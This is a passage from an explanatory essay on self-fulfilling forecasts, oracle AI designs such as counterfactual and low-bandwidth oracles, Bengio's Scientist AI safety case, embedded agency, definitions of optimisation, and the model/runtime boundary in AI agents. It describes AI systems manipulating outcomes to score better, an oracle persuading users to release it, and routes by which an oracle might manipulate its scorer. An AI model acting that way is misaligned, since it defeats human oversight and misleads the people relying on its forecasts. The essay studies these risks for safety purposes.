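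They also show that such cases are typical. The penalty for departing from an accurate forecast grows with the square of the departure, while the push on the outcome grows in direct proportion to it. Some small departure therefore improves the expected score, unless the push makes the outcome no easier to predict. Under squared error, this exception occurs at even odds, where a small push hardly changes how predictable the outcome is. An accurate forecast of 0.5 is also optimal if the slope is below one half. With the depot's slope of 0.8, any deviation from 0.5, however small, reduces the expected error.

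Suppose that f(p) = 0.36 + 0.4p instead. The only accurate forecast is 0.6, with an expected error of 0.24. Printing 0.8 raises the true probability to 0.68 and lowers the error to 0.232. The overstatement of 0.12 is exactly the most that Oesterheld and colleagues' bound allows for squared error:

|p − f(p)| ≤ slope × |p − ½|

Their bound is tight for slopes up to 0.5. Above that, optimal forecasts reach 0 or 1 and can't go further. At the depot, the bound allows an error of 0.4 for a forecast of 1, but the actual error is only 0.1.

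For events with two outcomes, a designer can make the forecaster's dishonesty as small as desired by using a scoring rule whose stakes grow exponentially along the probability scale. One version would lead the depot's forecaster to print 0.75 when the true probability is 0.70. A stronger version would lead it to print 0.55 when the true probability is 0.54. But the first version must penalize a small mistake near two thirds about 14 times as heavily as the same mistake near one half, and the second about 600,000 times as heavily. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that tightly limits dishonesty has this defect. They warn that an AI trained with such a rule might forecast much worse in the range where the rule penalizes mistakes lightly.

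Even this remedy fails when there are three or more outcomes. Every proper scoring rule leaves some error, and when the forecast's influence is weak, the error is at least proportional to that influence. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, scored by squared error, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true distribution and 0.15 from the accurate forecast. The simulations used random straight-line reaction curves, so they show that the problem is common in a toy setting, but not how large it would be in a real market.

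Even a perfect scoring rule for two outcomes would not settle what happens to the bank. It would still favour either the lowest or the highest accurate forecast, 0.1 or 0.9, because the choice affects the score.

### Which training procedures reward influence

An engineer might describe both newspapers as trained for accuracy, so she can't tell from that description which one she will get. Abram Demski wrote a short story about this problem, in which the makers of a machine called the Predict-O-Matic want it only to predict. An intern objects that people will act on its answers. Several answers might be valid, each leading to a different future, and the machine must somehow pick one.

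A mathematician in the story replies that the machine doesn't pick. Its training adjusts each output toward what then happened, whereas reinforcement learning tries outputs and strengthens those that earn a high reward. At the depot, suppose the newspaper currently prints 0.6, which makes the true probability 0.58. Adjusting the forecast toward the recorded outcomes lowers it, and repeated adjustments take it to 0.5. Reinforcement learning that rewards low error raises the forecast, eventually to 1, because a slightly higher forecast changes the true probability in a way that lowers the expected error. Both methods use the same data and the same measure of error, but only reinforcement learning gives the forecast credit for changing what happens at the depot.

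Selection can restore this credit. If a company corrects a hundred forecasters toward the record but keeps only the ten with the lowest error each year, it favours those whose forecasts have drifted toward 0 or 1.

A similar distinction appears in the theory of learners that improve as data arrive. A learner's *regret* is how much worse it did than the best fixed forecast would have done on the same outcomes. A newspaper that always prints 1 has an error of 0.1. On those outcomes, 0.9 would have had an error of 0.09, so the newspaper has regret and should lower its forecast. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that learners whose average regret of this kind vanishes converge to stability. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that other work defines regret by what would have happened under each alternative forecast. By that definition, printing 0.9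 would have had an error of 0.154, so the newspaper has no regret, and learning leads to the optimal forecast instead of the accurate one.

An economist in Demski's story compares the machine to a prediction market, where people bet on events and the price serves as the forecast. A trader profits by knowing more than the current price reflects. If the market puts the probability of an oil shortage at 0.1, she can bet on a shortage and then secretly buy up the oil, so traders can profit by making surprising things happen. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a more reassuring result for cases where the price itself influences the event. If every trader is a small part of the market, the price ends up close to a fixed point.

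Competition can even serve as a remedy. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes zero-sum scores for several forecasters whose predictions guide a decision, so that no forecaster gains from making the outcome easier for everyone to predict. The idea also works in the depot example if the newspaper prints the average of two forecasts and pays each forecaster the other's error minus her own. If both say 1, either can gain by saying 0.9 instead, but if both say 0.5, neither can gain by changing her forecast.

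The mathematician's defence has gaps. Correction toward the record doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast, since the forecasts can cycle. A predictor can also reach a fixed point without any concept of its own influence. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* describes a predictor whose model of the world contains another predictor, which in turn models another. In the depot example, the innermost predictor assumes no forecast and outputs 0.1. The next outputs 0.18, the one after that 0.244, and further layers approach 0.5. A single calculation thus produces the same sequence as repeated retraining.

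A deeper gap is that the story's characters mostly discuss where training ends up if it runs long enough, and say less about which programs it tends to find along the way. One of these might be an *inner optimizer*, a learned program that pursues its own goal, even though nothing in the training rewards influence. Demski accepted this criticism and didn't endorse any character's view.

The results above are theorems and small simulations. They show which procedures reward a learner for influencing what it predicts, but that reward matters only if the learner finds a way to exert the influence. In the depot example, it has to find only one number. A forecaster of a whole economy would have to discover which of many possible announcements make the economy easier to predict, and the proofs don't establish how readily large trained systems make such discoveries.

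### An oracle that learns only from unread answers

In this literature, an *oracle* is an AI system that can only answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume the worst case, in which an oracle is extremely intelligent and some answer would persuade its users to release it. Their *counterfactual oracle* is meant to have no reason to give that answer.

Each time the oracle answers, a random device decides whether to erase the answer. If it does, nobody reads the answer, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and pays the oracle by a proper scoring rule. Otherwise, the oracle receives nothing and shuts down before people read what it wrote. The reward is

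reward = (1 if erased, 0 if not) × score

The oracle can earn a reward only when no one reads its answer, so its best answer is the outcome it expects if that answer is erased. In the depot example, it answers 0.1. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as a causal diagram and confirms that no path leads from the actual world to the oracle's reward, so the oracle would earn no reward for an answer that led to its release.

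This closes the channel from readers to reward, but people still read most of the answers and react to them. When the newspaper prints the oracle's 0.1, the probability of a shortage becomes 0.18. Armstrong and O'Rourke show the same gap in a simulation in which a small neural network predicts the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, the profit becomes 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have earned 6, the oracle learns to answer 6, and the company then earns 7.8. The network's error falls to zero on erased answers but stays well above zero on the ones that people read. (The accurate public forecast would be 10.5.)

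This inaccuracy is an advantage for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) remarks that people who ask about future risks want answers that will prove false because somebody acts on them. An oracle gives such answers when it predicts what would happen without its warning. A prediction of what would happen without the forecast is much less interesting for prices, when thousands of people trade on the forecast every day.

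Armstrong and O'Rourke list several ways influence could return. The oracle could manipulate the automatic scorer if the scorer had a weakness. If people responded to an erasure by asking a second oracle, the first would have to predict a world shaped by the second's answer. Some questions have an answer only if somebody acts. For example, to learn whether a treatment works, people have to test it even after an erasure, when they haven't seen the oracle's advice.

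The erasures also slow learning, because the oracle gets feedback only from erased answers. If one answer in a hundred is erased, the oracle needs about a hundred thousand questions to get a thousand training examples. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* moves the erasures into the model that the system uses for planning, so no real answer has to be erased. The system then depends on its model being right about a world in which nobody reads its answers.

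Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, can choose only from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe, such as "yes" and "no". Its reward does depend on what happens after people read the answer, so it can still favour an answer that makes itself true. The list only limits how much harm this can do. Two such oracles might also give answers that are each harmless but dangerous in combination.

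### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a broader separation, in which a "Scientist AI" would explain and predict the world without having goals in it. Researchers could use it to speed up their work or to check an AI agent's proposed actions. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson et al., 2026) divides agency into the means to act, the pursuit of goals, and intelligence. It proposes limiting the first two and letting only intelligence grow.

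In July 2026 Bengio's non-profit organisation, LawZero, published *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), which *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls a formal safety case. The paper describes a Predictor that approximates the posterior given a fixed set of data. The data separate claims from measurements. For example, "The newspaper gave a shortage a probability of 0.9" records a claim, and the Predictor must still infer how likely the shortage was. This is meant to stop it from simply imitating what people say, including their goals.

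Its training must also be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that the measure of error, the updates and the choice among saved versions must not depend on what happens after somebody releases a forecast. This rules out both the reinforcement that pushes the newspaper's forecast to 1 and the yearly contest among a hundred forecasters.

The Predictor may still predict its own influence. It treats a published forecast as an intervention, so it can report that printing 0.9 would make the probability of a shortage 0.82. A separate program, the *scaffold*, decides what to publish. It looks for a number q that satisfies

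q = Predictor's probability of a shortage, given do(print q)

This gives 0.5 for the depot. It gives 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 for the bank, and the scaffold chooses among them by written criteria that people can audit. If no number satisfies the equation, the scaffold can publish the one that comes closest to satisfying it.

A scaffold that chooses 0.1 so that the bank survives is exercising control. Bengio and colleagues don't deny this, but they aim to keep such choices out of the Predictor and in code that people can read. The scaffold can also withhold an answer if the Predictor estimates that publishing it would raise the *log-odds* of some harm, log(p/(1 − p)), by more than a set limit compared with publishing nothing. Publishing 0.5 about the depot raises the log-odds of a shortage from −2.2 to 0. With any limit below 2.2, the system would publish nothing, and the town would have fewer shortages.

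Under this design, forecasts can still affect later Predictors, though more slowly, because people may record what happened after a forecast and include it in the next Predictor's data. Successive Predictors then resemble the retrained newspaper, which influences the town without being directed at any goal. A developer who dropped a version because its forecasts had turned out badly after release would break the rule, however, by selecting Predictors according to outcomes.

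The objection about inner optimizers applies here as well. Bengio and colleagues answer it with a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among all those with a similar training error, before training favours any of them. C is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. If one Predictor in a million were dangerous and training made such Predictors a hundred times more common, the probability would be at most one in ten thousand.

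The inequality is easy to establish, but the safety case also depends on R and C both being small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many false answers that fit together, and few Predictors would produce such a pattern by accident. They argue that C is small because consequence-invariant training has no signal that points toward harm. They do not measure either number, and a learned goal that also happened to reduce training error would weaken the second argument. The safety case also leaves out deliberate misuse, interactions among several Predictors, and harms that a single wrong forecast could cause, such as a bank run.

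Much of the system is still a specification. The paper states what the program that sorts claims from measurements must achieve, but gives no finished algorithm for it. Critics doubt the approach would be as sound in practice as on paper, and warn that it could arrive too late to matter because other AI systems are advancing quickly. Bengio thinks the honest Predictor can also become the core of a capable agent without losing its guarantees. The July paper doesn't prove this, since its guarantees cover only the Predictor, not the safety of agents built around it.

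## Where the optimising system ends and its surroundings begin

Bengio and colleagues draw a boundary between the Predictor and the scaffold that publishes its forecasts, and another between both programs and the people who read them. Nearly every result so far has relied on such a boundary to determine what counts as an action, what counts as an observation, and whose model is being discussed. Textbook problems specify the boundary in advance, but nothing specifies it for an agent made of the same matter as its surroundings.

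### An agent without given inputs and outputs

*Embedded Agency* contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who is a physical part of the world she is trying to change. Alexei's game is a function that turns button presses into pictures, so he can compare what different presses would do. Emmy has no such function, because her decision is itself an event in her environment. Only one of her possible decisions ever happens, so it is unclear what it means for her to choose the best one.

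Demski and Garrabrant list four complications. Emmy has no well-defined input and output channels, she is smaller than her environment, she can reason about and alter herself, and she is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her. These complications overlap. For example, an environment much larger than Emmy might contain a second robot that runs her program and has had the same experiences. When she decides to raise an arm, both robots raise one, and whether she controls one arm or both depends on what she counts as "herself".

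Her size also undermines the usual account of learning. Bayesian inference starts with a list of possible worlds and rules some of them out. Emmy can't store even one complete description of her world, so the true world isn't on her list, and many of the guarantees of Bayesian inference no longer apply. If she builds a cleverer successor, she has to make sure it will still serve her goals. She may also set up a subroutine to make money and find that its plans damage everything else she cares about.

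The *five-and-ten problem* is a precise form of the trouble with choosing. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program and searches for proofs about the consequences of each choice. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 pays more, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

Given enough time to search, this agent takes the 5. Let P be the statement "If the agent takes the 5 it gets 5, and if it takes the 10 it gets 0." If there were a proof of P, the agent would find it and take the 5, which would make the first half of P true. The second half would also be true, because the agent wouldn't take the 10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the agent can prove this. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, anyone who can prove that a proof of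 P would make P true can also prove P. So the agent finds a proof of P and takes the 5.

Making the agent slightly unsure of its own choice often doesn't help it judge the alternatives. Suppose it almost always turns left, and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects turning right to go badly because a damaged agent would do other foolish things, so it keeps turning left for a bad reason. Forcing it to try every action now and then works better, as long as it faces similar choices often enough to learn from them.

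### Systems that optimise as a whole

In *The ground of optimization*, the AI researcher Alex Flint defines an *optimising system* as a whole physical system that tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, its *basin of attraction*, even if something disturbs it on the way. The definition doesn't divide the system into an optimiser and the thing it optimises.

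The thermostat that switches its heater on at 18 degrees and off at 22 forms an optimising system together with the heater and the room. The target set is the range from 17.9 to 22.5 degrees. At the rates given in the first section, a room at 10 degrees reaches this range in 16 minutes, and a room at 30 degrees cools to it in 75. If someone opens a window for a while, the temperature returns to the range afterwards.

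Flint's examples of optimising systems include a program that finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still arrives at 1.414. (A negative guess would lead it to −1.414, so the basin is smaller than he suggests.) A team of builders with a blueprint also qualifies, because if someone removes a wall at night, the builders put it back the next day. Billiard balls in motion don't qualify, because moving one changes where they all come to rest. A satellite doesn't qualify either, because it stays in its new orbit after a push.

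A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but doesn't bring back a molecule placed outside, so Flint excludes it from optimising systems. Virgo and colleagues' theorem would admit it, as it admits the doorstop, because the theorem only requires a system to stay within the acceptable set once it is there, while Flint also requires it to get there from elsewhere.

Flint's main reason for dropping the division between optimiser and optimised is the example of a tree. A tree grows toward its full size from a seed, after losing a branch, and even after somebody cuts it off at the base, yet no part of it does the optimising while the rest is optimised. Its DNA is a poor candidate for the optimiser because every cell has a copy, and no copy does anything without the cell around it. Flint makes a similar argument about the human liver. A person can't earn money without one, but he thinks there is no answer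 to whether the liver is optimising the person's income, just as there is no answer to whether the planet or the star is "doing" the orbiting.

Some systems do divide fairly cleanly, and Flint treats this as a matter of degree. He calls it "duality", though in the first section's terms it is dualism. The heated room is highly dualistic, since it tolerates large disturbances to the air but stops working if somebody cuts one wire in the thermostat. It is also *retargetable*, because a small turn of the dial moves the whole system to a different temperature. A tree is much harder to retarget, since changing the shape of its leaves would require changing the genes in all its cells.

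### The ball in the bowl

An obvious objection is that a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl meets the definition. *Defining optimization* observes that most attempted definitions count any system with an attractor, including the ball, whereas people care about optimisation because it is in some way surprising or impressive.

Flint counts the ball on the slope as an optimising system, but a weak one. The system recovers if somebody moves or pushes the ball, but not if they put up a barrier or replace the ball with a cube. Adding a robot to get the ball to the bottom produces a combined system that withstands more kinds of disturbance, because the robot can lift the ball over the barrier. The combined system can also fail in new ways, since changing one sign in the robot's code could make it take the ball to the top of the slope. In the discussion of his essay, Flint also accepted a large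 planet that pulls in smaller ones as an optimising system, and conceded that he didn't yet have a good definition of agency.

One reviewer thought the definition left out learning, since an agent can steer many different worlds toward its goal without knowing beforehand which one it is in, and a ball can't. The definition also depends more on the observer than it first appears to, because someone has to decide what belongs to the whole system and which configurations to count. A program that only sets a variable to 0 has a basin of 256 values if the variable has 8 bits and about 4 billion if it has 32, though nobody would call the second program a better optimiser. Similarly, a satellite with thrusters that correct its orbit is an optimising system if the thrusters are counted as part of it, but otherwise the thrusters are an outside disturbance.

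A slightly earlier essay by Flint, *Feedback is central to agency*, comes closer to what the reviewer had in mind. It defines an agent as a device whose behaviour depends on the consequences of that behaviour, so that the system around it moves toward a target in many different environments. A car with sensors can reach the same address through different traffic, whereas a ball settles in whichever hollow it is in.

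A car that follows a memorized series of turns has no feedback, while one that edges left whenever something is too close on the right has some, like a thermostat. Most self-driving cars also simulate many possible plans before choosing one. This search is a feedback process inside the larger one between the car and the road, and the simulation has to describe a road that the chosen plan will affect.

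A self-driving car first works out where the other vehicles are and then plans. It could instead keep all its raw sensor data and search through every combination of a plan and an explanation of the data. With a thousand explanations and a thousand plans, it would have to check a million combinations instead of two thousand separate options. Flint concludes that beliefs are a by-product of the split between perception and planning. On this account, an agent has an identifiable model of its surroundings because the split saves computation. How detailed the beliefs have to be depends on whether the separation principle holds.

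The tree complicates this picture too, because it sends roots toward water and branches toward light without, as far as anyone knows, searching through plans. This essay also relies on a boundary between a system and its surroundings, which *The ground of optimization* does not, because a "device" can form a loop with "the world" only if the two are separate.

### Reading the line off the statistics

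Supporters of the free energy principle define the line by conditional independence. They divide a system's variables into internal states μ, external states η and *blanket states* b, through which the other two influence each other. The blanket states form a *Markov blanket* if

p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) × p(η | b)

Once the blanket states b are known, the internal states μ carry no further information about the external states η. For a heating controller, the natural choice is to let μ be the controller's memory, η the room, and b the thermometer reading and heater switch.

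Jelle Bruineberg and Martin Biehl, each writing with colleagues, have criticized this use of Markov blankets, mainly because it treats a statistical property as a physical boundary. The equation can also hold where there is no physical boundary, such as between moments in time. In the noisy room with the heater off, the temperature at one o'clock is a Markov blanket between the temperatures at noon and at two, because someone who knows it can't predict the two o'clock temperature any better by also learning the noon temperature.

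The equation can also fail when the system has an obvious edge. Suppose the controller stores an estimate based on many noisy readings, and can only switch the heater on or off. The heater is on and the latest reading is 19, so the room might be at 18 or at 20. If the stored estimate is 18.2, then 18 becomes more likely. The memory therefore carries information about the room that the reading and the switch don't, and this memory makes the controller good at inference. The independence returns if b includes every past reading and switch position, since the controller computes its estimate from them, but a record of the past isn't a surface.

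Ramstead and colleagues reply that the method keeps two models distinct. A scientist models a thing, and the thing behaves as if it were modelling its surroundings. They treat the partition as a precondition because, they argue, something whose states couldn't be distinguished from everything else wouldn't exist as a thing. This is consistent, but it means that researchers assume the blanket rather than discover it. Someone who wants to know whether the heater belongs to the agent has to decide which variables are internal before testing the equation.

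### Allowing every line at once

A *Cartesian frame* is one way of dividing a set of possible worlds between an agent and an environment. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, define it by the agent's options, the environment's options, and a rule that assigns a possible world to each pair. A small frame fits in a table:

| | Cold night | Mild night |
|---|---|---|
| Heater on | comfortable | too hot |
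| Heater off | too cold | comfortable |

Each of the four cells is a possible world. A property of worlds is *controllable* if the agent can choose one row in which every cell has the property and another in which none does. "The heater is on" is controllable, but "the room is comfortable" isn't, because each row has one cell where the room is comfortable and one where it isn't.

A property is *observable* if the agent can make its choice depend on it. For any two rows, there must be a row that matches the first wherever the property holds and the second wherever it doesn't. "The night is cold" isn't observable here, because the table has no row for "on if cold, off if mild". A thermometer outside the window would add that row and its opposite:

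| | Cold night | Mild night |
|---|---|---|
| On if cold | comfortable | comfortable |
| On if mild | too cold | too hot |

With all four rows, the agent can observe whether the night is cold. It can also control whether the room is comfortable, since one new row guarantees comfort and the other prevents it. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) works through the same structure with an umbrella and rain.

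Garrabrant also proves that no property can be both observable and controllable if the environment has at least one option. Suppose a column contained a world with some property and a world without it. If the agent could observe the property, it could adopt the rule "if it holds, do what makes it fail, and if it fails, do what makes it hold", which contradicts itself. An observable property must therefore be the same throughout each column, while a controllable one varies within every column.

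This does not rule out a thermostat, even though a thermostat observes the temperature it controls. A possible world here is a whole history, so the temperature at six o'clock and the temperature at seven are different properties. The thermostat observes the first and influences the second.

Nothing in the first table marks the heater's side as the agent. Transposing the table makes the weather the agent, with cold and mild as its options, and the heater its environment. Garrabrant and colleagues call the result the *dual* of the frame. Kalman's recipe also transposes a matrix, but transposing a frame doesn't turn an estimation problem into a control problem. An observer could also treat the heater and weather together as one agent with four options, in an environment with only one. That agent controls everything and observes only what is already certain. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*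 describes the opposite case, a bystander with a single option who observes everything and controls nothing. "Observing" has an unusual sense here, because an agent with only one option can trivially make its choice depend on anything.

The framework is good for comparing lines but doesn't determine which one to use. It also assumes that the agent can freely pick any row, which sets Emmy's problem aside without solving it. And adding a single column can overturn its verdict on what the agent controls. Suppose the first table had a third column for a power cut, in which both rows led to the same dark, cold house. The agent would then control nothing, not even the heater, because it couldn't prevent any property that this house has or ensure any property that the house lacks. Garrabrant handles such cases with an operation that assumes the power cut doesn't happen, but somebody has to decide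 when to use it.

### Moving the line from the thermostat to the boiler

Virgo and colleagues let an observer choose the line. To see what depends on that choice, suppose that a gas boiler and radiators replace the electric heater:

| Line drawn around | Observations | Actions | What a world model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thermostat | thermometer reading | "on" and "off" signals | how the boiler responds to a signal, and the room to the boiler |
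| The thermostat and boiler | thermometer reading, gas pressure, temperature of the returning water | heat sent to the radiators | how the room responds to heat |
| The thermostat, boiler and room | weather, visitors | heat lost to the street | how the street responds, which is hardly at all |

If the boiler takes ten minutes to warm up, that delay is part of the world in the first row and part of the agent in the second. In the third row, the room's temperature is an internal state of the agent, so keeping it steady looks more like an animal regulating its own body than like controlling something outside.

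The running-sum controller that cancelled the sunshine shows the same thing in algebra. Its rule was a = −0.5s − 0.1q, where s is the deviation and q is the sum of past deviations. Suppose the boiler now delivers only 80% of the heat the controller requests. If we draw the boundary around the controller alone, the policy is the same as before and the transition probabilities have changed. If we draw it around the controller and boiler together, the room responds to heat as before, but the policy has become a = −0.4s − 0.08q. The temperatures are identical hour by hour under both descriptions, so measuring the room cannot show whether the agent now has an outdated model or a weaker policy.

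Some boundaries between a system and its surroundings are better than others. A boundary through the middle of the boiler would turn every pipe it crossed into a channel for observations and actions, and would make both halves hard to describe. Flint's test for dualism is whether slight damage to one part stops the whole system from reaching its target. This test identifies the thermostat but would miss a controller with three processors, any one of which can fail harmlessly.

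*Agency at the Interface* (Horibe and Suzuki, 2025) looks for distinctions that don't depend on an observer. One example is the bacterium *E. coli*, which turns down its genes for respiration when its surroundings get warmer, in anticipation of an oxygen shortage. When warmth stops predicting a shortage, the bacteria can evolve to weaken the link. Warmth therefore matters to how the bacterium works, whether or not a biologist records it. Horibe and Suzuki concede that observers still have to discover such variables, and that the statistical measures for finding them describe the system from outside. Their approach narrows the choice of variables, but it doesn't determine whether the boiler is part of the agent.

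### A line that engineers built

Many AI agents are deliberately designed with an internal boundary. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents that consist of a language model and a *runtime*, the ordinary software around it. The model writes text, such as a plan or a request to run a program. The runtime carries out the request, adds the result to the model's next input, and controls when to retry and when to stop. The interface between the two is called the "Cartesian cut", after Descartes's division between mind and body. The runtime also manages the agent's memory and permissions, and the model receives information about these only if the runtime includes it in the input text.

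The paper contrasts these agents with brains. Nervous systems evolved to regulate behaviour, with fast reflexes in the spinal cord and brainstem and newer circuits that adjust the older ones. Prediction developed because it improved control. Language models first learn to predict text, and engineers add the means of control afterwards.

One advantage of this order is that human text already records the results of skilled control, so the model doesn't have to rediscover them by trial and error. Another is that developers can log what crosses the interface and restrict which tools the agent may use. But a small change in the input format can alter the agent's behaviour, and a badly designed runtime can hide what a model can do. The interface may also look more transparent than it is, since the reasons a model writes down may not be the ones that produced its output.

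This is convincing as a description of how these agents work, and it repeats the boiler example in software. Suppose a tool fails 20% of the time and the runtime tries it up to three times. If the failures are independent, the model receives a failure in 0.8% of cases. Removing the retries makes these failures 25 times as common. Someone who draws the line around the model would say that its world has become less reliable, while a user who draws it around the whole product would say that the agent has become worse.

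The contrast with brains is less clear-cut than the paper suggests. Its own summary assigns different tasks to different brain regions. For example, the cerebellum helps predict the results of movements, while loops through the basal ganglia help select actions. The difference seems to be how densely the parts are connected. Whether a narrow connection does harm depends on what has to pass through it. In the noisy room, the estimator can send the regulator a single number and the pair still performs as well as any controller could. If the heater might be wired backwards, the regulator also needs to know how uncertain the estimator is. The paper argues that much of what matters for control, such as confidence and competing costs, is hard to express in text. This is plausible, but the paper reports no experiment of its own and doesn't measure how much any agent loses as a result.

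One of the disadvantages the paper lists is that agents trained on passive records are poor at judging what will happen when they act. But according to the paper, the cut is independent of training, and a model trained by acting and seeing the results can have exactly the same interface. This disadvantage is therefore mainly an argument against training only on records, and a wider interface wouldn't fix it.

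The paper describes two alternatives to the present design. Developers can keep the cut and leave all action to people, as in Bengio's Scientist AI, though advice can still influence what people do. Or they can train one system to handle its own memory, stopping and recovery, which might make it more robust but would leave outsiders fewer places to inspect or restrict it. The paper treats the choice as an empirical question. If agents with a strong cut become reliable over long tasks and insensitive to the details of their runtime, there will be less reason to remove it.

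It predicts that developers will drift toward the second option anyway. Models trained on the results of using tools learn rules for retrying and stopping that used to be in the runtime. Companies may also increasingly sell the model and its runtime as one product. The user then sees a single agent, and only the company can examine the cut inside the product.
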